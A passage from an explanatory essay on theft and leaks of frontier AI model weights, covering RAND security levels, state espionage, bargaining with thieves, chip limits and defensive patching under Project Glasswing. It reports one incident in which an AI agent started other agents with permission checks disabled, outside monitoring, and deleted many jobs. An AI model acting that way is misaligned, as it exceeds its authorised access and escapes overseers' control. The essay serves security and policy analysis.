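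Some researchers also want models to be corrigible, meaning that they let their overseers correct them or shut them down. This would do little to restore the developer's control after a theft, because the developer has no way to reach the stolen copy. If the model accepts correction from whoever is running it, it will accept correction from the thief. The thief can also retrain a model that accepts correction only from its developer, since fine-tuning changes the weights whether or not the model accepts it.

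Corrigibility could still matter if the thief lost control of the model. Suppose a hidden fault caused the stolen copy to act against the thief's wishes. If the copy still accepted shutdown, the thief could turn it off, which would benefit everyone else too.

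## Could a state steal frontier weights in secret, and how would that differ from a public leak?

A highly capable state could probably steal a frontier model's weights today, and the developer might not find out for months. Anthropic has acknowledged that no frontier developer, including itself, is secure against the most sophisticated state attackers. The developer could not correct the state's copy, just as it could not correct a publicly leaked one. But a state would have good reasons to keep the weights to itself, and other governments may be able to bargain with a single holder if they know about the theft.

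### RAND's scale

The standard analysis is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND. They interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. They also looked for real attacks on other digital systems that a thief could repeat against an AI developer.

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups:

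- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around the main defences altogether
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
- gaining physical access
- attacking through suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people inside the company

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes somewhere. A developer has to guard against all nine groups of routes, because even excellent software security does not stop a bribed employee. One forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine can let an attacker bypass the other defences.

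RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
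| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users; eight independent layers |

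Whether a state poses an SL4 or SL5 threat depends partly on how much it wants the weights. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but give only a handful top priority. The same intelligence agency could therefore be an SL4 threat to one model and an SL5 threat to a more valuable successor.

RAND says that a system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant for, but that one could only "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5, the highest level, stops most of the attackers it is meant for. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It also thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system, which includes any system that serves a model to customers online, from a determined and capable state.

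The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about states. Some thought SL3 defences would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest ones. RAND's ratings of each route are rough averages of these opinions. By those ratings, eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

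Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave its hardware. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at one megabit per second, which gives the developer far more time to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 185 days to about 46, and an insider with a portable drive might not need the network at all. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and cheap, while others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work.

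### Where the leading developers stand

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She said a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to have the option of SL5 by about 2028.

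Eighteen months later, the leading companies' security seems roughly unchanged. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3.

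Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but outside reviewers can miss weaknesses as easily as defences.

Anthropic's own risk report supports the overall picture. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company aims its protections at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several newly discovered software flaws, as out of scope. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated ones may partly explain Rosen's verdict.

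Anthropic lists ten controls on access to its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. It withheld its caveats about six of the ten. This denies useful information to attackers but also makes it hard for anyone else to judge how well the controls work.

The company expects preventing theft to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with less mature security than others, and because attackers are improving faster than its defences. It also expects the motive for theft to grow as it closes the easier ways of exploiting its models, for example by checking customers more strictly. If that is right, the better developers' bans, filters and monitoring work, the more a determined adversary gains by stealing the weights and escaping all of them.

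Better security would also slow the companies down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Thiergart doubts they could simply copy the government's methods. US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its engineers are not American citizens, and strict rules about who may know what would make research much less productive. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could still do much more and that the government should require it.

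### Signs of espionage

In February 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that they had seen no direct attacks by state-linked groups on frontier models. More signs of spying on AI companies have appeared since then, but no state theft of frontier weights has been confirmed.

Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It expected more such applications and warned that state-backed groups might pressure employees after they joined. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff.

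These incidents suggest that someone is trying the human routes of attack that RAND describes, which good software security cannot block. They don't show that a state was after weights. An applicant with a false name may only want the salary, and a listening device in a meeting room would pick up research plans rather than terabytes of weights. Thiergart's example of a human route is a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

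There is stronger evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six of them of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Distillation does not require stealing weights, though, and a company that can get most of what it wants this way has less reason to steal them.

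### How long a theft could stay hidden

States have kept large intrusions secret for more than a year. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo described an attack that began in 2019, which experts attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and 18,000 organisations installed them. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the US Treasury, and controlled each intrusion by hand. They had access for about 14 months before anyone detected them.

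SolarWinds may even be a misleadingly easy case, because it eventually became public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of never had. So Google's February 2026 finding is weak evidence that no state has tried.

An incident in Anthropic's August report shows how a developer can miss activity on its own machines. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of them. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A spy who only copied files would not have caused such obvious damage. However, Anthropic's separate controls on access to its weights might have caught the spy, and the company has since added controls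 that would very likely have stopped the agents.

Late discovery does less harm when someone has stolen access instead of weights. The same report describes apparent unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which Anthropic ended within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the outsiders had taken the weights, they would have kept the model no matter how quickly the company reacted.

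A developer that doesn't know about a theft may also make other decisions badly. Suppose it waits six months to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to keep it away from attackers. If an attacker already has a copy, the delay mainly hurts defenders, but a developer unaware of the theft has no reason to end it.

### Why a state would steal weights

Several obvious motives for stealing weights are weak. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which Banerjee describes as a hastily written list of motives, argues that a state would struggle to make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because a country like Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

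Weights also reveal a model's architecture but few of the secret methods the developer used to make it. Banerjee thinks, however, that a thief who reached the weights would probably have taken many of those secrets too. Thiergart considers the secrets even harder to protect than the weights, since an important one may fit in a couple of lines of code. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, accordingly rates a company's protection of its weights separately from its protection of its research secrets.

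Misuse is a more convincing motive. A state could train away the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development without any developer monitoring it. A state might also want a model that the developer has not released. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research too, and perhaps overtake the United States.

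A theft before release removes all the benefit of a staged rollout, because the thief already has the full model. The developer may not have finished testing it or training it to refuse dangerous requests. Outside users have not been able to look for its faults, and the people it could harm have had no warning. Anthropic, for example, held Mythos 5 back from general release until it had finished the safeguards for Fable 5, the public version with the same weights. A state that stole the weights during that wait would have had the model before the public, and without those safeguards.

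In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. But keeping a method secret protects people less if someone steals the model that discovered it, because the thief may be able to use the model to find it again. Faisal cites a National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

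Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish stolen weights. Admitting to the theft would harm its diplomatic relations, and the developers would tighten their security, which could prevent the state from stealing the next model. The state could not easily pass the model off as its own either, because the developer could test any suspicious public model for a hidden watermark.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from AI Futures, describes a less cautious state. China steals an American model called Agent-2 and gives it to a Chinese company that is more than six months behind. The company fine-tunes the model and plans to release it as "Deep-1". The theft was not subtle, so China has little secrecy left to protect. A real government might make the same choice if it cared more about catching up than about the diplomatic consequences. The release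 would turn the theft into a public leak only if the company published the weights, because selling access to Deep-1 would still leave them with just one new holder.

### One holder or thousands

The table compares a secret theft by a state with a public leak of the same model.

| | Secret theft by a state | Public leak | What this means for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | One at first | Thousands | Governments can bargain with one state but not with thousands of people |
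| Whether the developer knows | Perhaps not for months or years | Usually within days | Warnings and repairs start later after a secret theft |
| Computing power | Often enough to run many copies at once | Anything from a laptop to rented data-centre chips | A state can do more with its copy, so limiting that one copy achieves more |
| Motive to keep the copy private | Strong in most cases | None, since the files are already public | A state may restrict access for its own reasons |
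| Law and reputation | Little to fear from foreign courts, but exposure is embarrassing | Companies and hosting sites have to worry about copyright; anonymous users mostly don't | Diplomacy may influence a state, and takedown notices may slow a leak |

In both cases, the developer can no longer recall, filter, monitor or update the stolen copy. After a secret theft, though, someone might still persuade the thief to do some of these things. To try, a government needs to know about the theft, be fairly sure who did it, and have something to offer or threaten. It also has to be willing to reveal what it knows, which could expose the spies or surveillance that detected the theft.

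Even then, it would be hard to make the state delete the model. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive, so no inspector could be confident that the state had destroyed its last copy. An agreement on how the state may use the model is more realistic, because some uses have visible effects. For example, a government could threaten to retaliate if the state used the model in a cyberattack, though it might struggle to prove which model the attackers had used.

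Bargaining is most promising when the fault also endangers the thief. If the developer discovers that the model hides its true aims, the state that stole it has a strong reason to want to know. The developer could describe the fault and how to repair it. This would be a weak substitute for an update, because the thief would decide whether to believe the warning and apply the repair. But if the fault is that the model is good at hacking other countries' power grids, the thief may consider it an advantage.

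Each additional holder of the weights makes an agreement less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has an 80% chance of keeping the agreement. The chance that everyone keeps it is 80% with one holder, 51% with three and about 1% with 20. After a public leak, nobody could list everyone who would have to agree.

After a secret theft, the weights may soon spread beyond the state that stole them. That state could sell them to an ally or give them to one of its companies, as in the Deep-1 scenario. A second state could also steal them from the first, whose security may be no better than the original developer's. Governments that hope to bargain would therefore do best to start early, but that is difficult if they learn about the theft 14 months late.

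One advantage of a public leak is that everybody knows about it. Researchers can study the leaked model, and defenders can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. After a secret theft, only the thief and the developer have the model, and only the thief knows it was stolen.

Whether a public leak is worse than secret theft by a state depends on what the model can do. If it could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon, a public leak is probably worse, because it reaches many more amateurs, and a state with its own weapons programme may have little to learn from the model. If the model is most dangerous when an organisation runs thousands of copies, as in a large cyber campaign or an effort to build more powerful AI, one well-equipped state may be more dangerous than the public.

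### A theft during a pause

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a state theft that would undermine an especially drastic correction. In its scenario, an American company has built a model that can make long-term plans and run experiments at superhuman speed. Early estimates suggest that it makes AI research ten times as fast. The company doesn't know how to control the model safely, so it decides to pause development for at least a few months to work on safeguards. If it can't find adequate ones, it plans to ask the government to prevent anyone from building models above a certain capability level.

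During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with the help of someone inside the company. It tries to overtake the United States by using the model to build more powerful ones. Wasil and colleagues see two ways this could end in disaster. The state may lose control of the AI because it lacks the safeguards the company was waiting for, or it may find safeguards that work and use the AI to attack other countries.

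A developer can pause its own work as a correction, but a theft defeats the purpose of the pause even if the company keeps its own copy switched off. The pause was meant to stop anyone from running or building on the model until it was safe, and the company's decision bound everyone only while it had sole control of the model. The theft could also make the company less willing to continue the pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that the state would need 12 months to build the next model by itself, and that the stolen model makes its research five times as fast. It would then need only 2.4 months, less than the length of a three-month pause. A company that knew this would be under great pressure to restart before its safeguards were ready, and so would its government.

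Wasil and colleagues conclude that the US government would have few good options left. Weights cannot be "unreleased", and limiting the damage might require an agreement with everyone who had them. They therefore concentrate on prevention. The government could lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker, disrupt its hackers, or require companies to do the most dangerous research in a secure national laboratory.

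Wasil and colleagues' scenario assumes, among other things, that leading developers would invest heavily in security and still be unable to stop states. That assumption has held up well, since it matches what Anthropic wrote about itself two years later. Theft with inside help is also plausible, given the false job applicants and Anthropic's decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its protections cover.

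It is less certain that a stolen model could speed up research so much. In August 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but it was less confident than before because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure further progress. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model and carry out its experiments, and might lack the research secrets that made the model useful to its developer.

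The assumption that the state would press ahead is the most doubtful. The insider who helped steal the weights might also know why the company had paused, and a government that learned the company couldn't control its own model would have reason to be careful. But it might dismiss the pause as a trick, or decide that the chance of getting ahead was worth the danger. Bargaining could help most here, since neither government wants an AI that nobody controls. The company could share its evidence of the danger, and the two governments could try to agree to wait.

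That would require the Americans to know about the theft. In the scenario, intelligence agencies see signs that foreign governments may be planning one, but Wasil and colleagues do not say how soon anyone would discover it. If nobody did, the company would maintain its pause, believing it had stopped the model everywhere, while the state continued the research without the safeguards.

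## Which correction options fade slowly after a theft, and how fast?

A thief who has a model's weights still needs chips and software to run them, and defenders may already have fixed some of the weaknesses the model could exploit. Governments and developers can still limit the damage by keeping chips from the thief, speeding up those fixes, asking websites to remove public copies, and pressuring the thief once they know who it is.

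Researchers have measured the defenders' head start in computer security at roughly four to seven months, after which anyone can download a comparable model. A theft ends that head start sooner, but only over the thief and anyone the thief supplies. Limits on chips could restrain a large operation for years, although nobody has tried them against someone known to hold stolen frontier weights.

### Chips and cloud providers

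Governments can ban exports of advanced chips, and cloud companies can refuse to rent theirs out. How much these measures help depends on how many copies of the model the thief wants to run.

Suppose the model has a trillion weights at one byte each, so the file takes up about 1 terabyte. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the weights but leaves little room for intermediate results from the conversations the model is handling. Two servers, with 16 chips in total, can hold the weights and still have more than half their memory free. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the chips for one copy cost $480,000. Ten thousand copies need 160,000 chips, which cost $4.8 billion.

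An export ban is unlikely to keep 16 chips from a determined buyer, and the model in the example would need only eight if the thief compressed the weights to half a byte each. Toner, who works on AI policy, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

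Cloud companies can check their customers and close accounts, but they would have trouble recognising a stolen model. A developer could give them a digital fingerprint of its file to search for, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Confidential computing, which hides a developer's weights from the cloud company, would also hide a thief's copy. A rental of 16 chips looks like ordinary business, at $48 an hour if we assume each chip costs $3 an hour, but an unknown customer who wants thousands of chips is easier to notice.

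A thief with its own hardware avoids these checks. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes this point about terrorists who might run cheap models such as DeepSeek's on their own machines to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Running a stolen model on a large scale may cost far more than the theft saves. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what would happen if developers improved their models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each task, rather than by training them more. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for the extra computing. If training cost $500 million and running the model at the developer's scale cost $2 billion a year, the theft would save a fifth of the first year's $2.5 billion bill.

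The thief's chips would also handle fewer tasks if each task took more computing. If each took 100 times as much, 160,000 chips would handle only as many tasks as 1,600 did before. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much computing per task improves results about as much as using 10^0.7, or five, times as much in training. A thief who could use only a hundredth of the developer's computing per task would therefore get results like those of a model trained with a twenty-fifth of the computing.

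Ord warns against relying too heavily on this formula, because the benefit varies. It is largest for long tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as some programming and probably the search for software flaws. But a thief can concentrate its chips on one important target instead of dividing them evenly. It can also house the chips in many buildings, since this work, unlike training, does not benefit much from a single huge data centre.

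Chip limits restrict how much a thief can do with a copy, but they cannot take the copy away. Answering one dangerous question takes very little computing power, while running a large cyber campaign or automating AI research takes a great deal. Even a state that already owns enough chips for such a project might have to divert them from other work.

The limits also weaken over time. Toner thinks an AI ability that needs a world-class cluster at first will often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A stolen file does not shrink by itself, but the thief can compress it, use it to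 train a smaller model, or wait for better chips.

A government can also relax export controls much faster than that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner mentioned reports that the United Arab Emirates would receive hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips, more than the 160,000 in the example. Chip companies defend such deals by arguing that China would otherwise sell the same thing. Toner rejected that argument, saying China could not make the chips. The deal was unrelated to stolen weights, but it shows that export controls depend on continued government support.

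If a thief wants thousands of copies but has few chips, chip limits could hold them back for a few years. This is a reasonable guess based on Toner's rough account of past trends.

### Serving software and know-how

Weights are useless without software that performs the right calculations on them in the right order. Participants in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* considered how a thief might use an unreleased model with only its weights file.

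The file contains large arrays of numbers, and their names and sizes reveal much of the model's structure, such as its number of layers. The file may not reveal the activation function, a simple formula the model applies to numbers between its main calculations. If the model uses the same standard formula everywhere and there are five candidates, an engineer can find it by running five tests and keeping the formula that gives the best answers. But if each of 80 layers might use a different one of the five, there are 5⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁶, combinations, far too many to try.

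One participant guessed that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas had gone into the model. Programmers needed a fair amount of effort to get Gemma, an open model from Google, working properly, even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from.

Such a wide range has little value as a forecast. The participants also doubted that a thief would face the problem in this form, since anyone who can steal the weights can very likely steal part of the code. Banerjee adds that if a developer has trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief may be able to get technical secrets out of the model by asking it. The thief would have to get the model running first, but the secrets might then help them run it better or build the next model.

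About a week after the leaked LLaMA weights spread, Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the model on a laptop. Meta had already published the architecture and its own code, so writing software to run a secret frontier model would probably take longer. A skilled team with some of the developer's code might need days or weeks, and a team without it might need months. AI coding agents would shorten the work. The thief's first working version would probably need more chips for each answer, which would make a shortage of chips worse until the thief improved the software.

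### The defenders' head start

A dangerous ability in a new model can also be useful for defence, if defenders get it first. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model first shows an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner proposed the idea in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous models from spreading at all. Toner thinks that would fail, and would require ever more intrusive surveillance, because any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. A short delay is worth having if people use it well. For example, they could train power grid operators to handle AI-driven attacks, or screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers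 these only as sketches, and warns that the delay might be too short or the preparations too difficult.

Two groups have measured the buffer for hacking by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the institute's July estimate as four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three of the institute's simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar result from an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

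These figures apply if nobody steals the closed model. A thief gets the ability on the day of the theft, while other attackers still have to wait. After outsiders got into Mythos Preview, Schappert (2026) pointed out in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* that stolen access can shorten the head start in the same way.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing is the best available test of what defenders can do with such a head start. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 to secure important software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones.

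Some partners also fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that this took more than 100 developers about two months. Across the industry, *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. (A CVE is an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws.) Disclosure often comes with a fix, but the count does not show how many users were protected.

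Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
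|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 more flaws while Anthropic reported 3,491 more. At that rate they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 on the list, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Some flaws are real but too unimportant to fix, some reports were only days old, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

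Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch. That figure presumably covers only bugs already patched. Since the project was six weeks old, the figure would leave out most bugs that are slow to patch.

Checking and fixing the flaws had become harder than finding them. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduces it, checks its severity and writes a report. A maintainer then has to design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The opt-in service let projects request free scans, and maintainers who joined did much of the checking themselves.

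The hobbyist known as pancake, who maintains most of the analysis tool radare2 alone, received 372 reports in one night and found no false alarms among them. The project's policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws and rated another six as low in severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

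VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, judges the project more harshly, counting only 217 fixes, with just 15 since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic keeps two lists. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, but Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed". The larger figure was 421 in early September, according to an earlier VulnCheck post (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in two months. Cornelißen adds that neither list includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

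VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the danger was overstated, as VulnCheck inferred, or that defenders repaired the flaws in time.

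Schneier, a security specialist, raises a different objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and complaining that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. If Mythos is no better, restricting it gave defenders little head start, because attackers could already use something as good. There is some evidence that Mythos is better. When the 372 reports arrived, Pancake had already fixed everything found with early access to an OpenAI security tool, although Anthropic's scanning software deserves part of the credit for those reports. Mozilla's jump from one version to the next is weaker evidence, since Mozilla may also have put more people on the task.

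A finished patch protects only those who install it. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies take weeks or months to do so. One security executive told Alspach that AI can also chain several flaws, so a company that repairs only the most serious ones may still be open to attack. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as stricter default settings and multifactor login.

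The head start was therefore long enough for a well-staffed company like Mozilla to fix its own product, but too short for much of the open-source world. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a burst of disclosures of critical flaws in late October, nicknamed "Black October", that strained emergency response teams. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, and expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

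An earlier theft of Mythos Preview's weights would have been worse, because maintainers had patched only 97 of the reported open-source flaws by 22 May, compared with 629 by November. A thief who had the model in May could probably have found many of the same flaws, since different searchers often find the same ones. By November, Anthropic's ledger listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and maintainers had fixed some flaws before Anthropic reported them.

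A repair lasts much longer than the head start that made it possible, but newer models may find other flaws. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder simulated attack on a network with no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

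### Takedowns and prosecution

If the thief publishes the weights, the developer can ask hosting sites to remove them. Sites usually comply, because ignoring a valid copyright notice can make them liable. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can upload it again within minutes, and each new upload needs another notice.

A developer that kept sending takedown notices could probably keep a leaked model off the main sites for longer than Meta did with LLaMA. Casual users might then give up, but anyone with a serious purpose could still use a torrent or a private exchange. The known leaks suggest that a takedown on its own delays people by days at most, but no developer has tried a long campaign against a dangerous model.

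The law may restrain businesses for longer. A company with customers, offices and bank accounts has much more to lose by openly selling access to a stolen model than an anonymous user does. Even if courts decided that weights can't be copyrighted, trade secret law might still let the developer sue at least the thief and those who knew about the theft.

Legal options have time limits. In the United States, a company generally has three years to sue under the federal trade secrets law, starting when it discovered the theft or should have. For most federal crimes, prosecutors have five years from the offence to bring charges, so if a theft stays hidden for 14 months, they have lost almost a quarter of that time.

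Prosecution works best against an insider or a criminal whom the police can arrest. It may deter other thieves, and a police search could recover some of the copies. Prosecution is unlikely to reach a foreign intelligence officer who stays in their own country, and a conviction cannot recover copies that the defendant has already passed on.

### Tracing the copy and pressing the thief

A developer can look for a stolen copy by testing suspicious services for a hidden watermark, such as the unusual response to a secret passphrase that Banerjee suggests. This doesn't work if a state keeps the model for its own hackers, because the developer has no service to test. The thief can also try to train the response away, or use the stolen model's answers to train a new one that may not respond to the passphrase. Even a clear result would prove only which model the service is running, not who stole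 it, since the service's owner might have bought the weights from someone else. No one knows how long such a watermark would survive in a frontier model.

Once a government has identified the thief, it can impose sanctions, such as freezing a company's assets or cutting off its supply of chips. It can also threaten to retaliate if a state uses the model in certain ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further and propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

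A threat of this kind could work against a state that wants to run a stolen model on 160,000 chips, because a large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. It is almost useless against 16 chips in an office. It might also start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Sanctions and threats could last for years if governments keep them up. That is a judgement, because no government has publicly used either over stolen frontier weights.

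### Why nobody can verify deletion

A government might instead offer the thief something in return for deleting the model, but it could never be sure that no copy remained on a portable drive.

Researchers face a small version of this problem when they delete data that a company used to train a model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that removes records from one store and documents each step, but acknowledges that this does not establish that the records are gone from backups, caches, saved versions of the model or other copies. The company in that case is presumably trying to delete the data, while a state that stole weights might be trying to keep them.

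Nuclear agreements are easier to verify than agreements covering model weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes controls on nuclear weapons as "at least somewhat enforceable" because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even so, those controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. An inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock and comparing the result with the records, but a similar check would not reveal that someone had copied a file, because the original is still there.

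Two states could agree that the thief may keep the model but must remove its most dangerous abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a similar commitment for models in general, in which each country would use unlearning after training to weaken a model's abilities in a dangerous field. Inspectors could check by repeating part of the work that the country's chips had done and comparing the results. The paper rates this as moderately feasible within one to five years, but says that current unlearning methods are insufficient and that the problem may be unsolvable for advanced models. A state could also keep a copy of the original model.

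Chips are easier to inspect than files. Inspectors could check what a large data centre is running, and Toner thinks that features built into chips might one day help verify agreements between the United States and China, after much more technical work. An agreement that limits large-scale use is therefore easier to check than one that requires deletion, but it would not cover hidden copies used on a small scale.

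### How long each option lasts

The table covers correction options for a stolen or leaked copy and those that a theft leaves intact. A time scale is marked "measured" if someone has observed it in a real case or an experiment, and "judgement" if it rests on reasoning or an estimate.

| When it fades | Option | What wears it down | Time scale and its basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost at once | Recall, staged rollout, filters, bans, usage monitoring and model updates | The thief runs the copy on other machines | Immediate; follows from how these options work, and leaks confirm it for recall |
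| Days to months | Refusals trained into the weights | Cheap fine-tuning | Hours or days; judgement, from experiments on open-weight models |
| Days to months | Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Fine-tuning on the missing material | Days if the material is easy to get, months or more if not; judgement, from experiments on small models |
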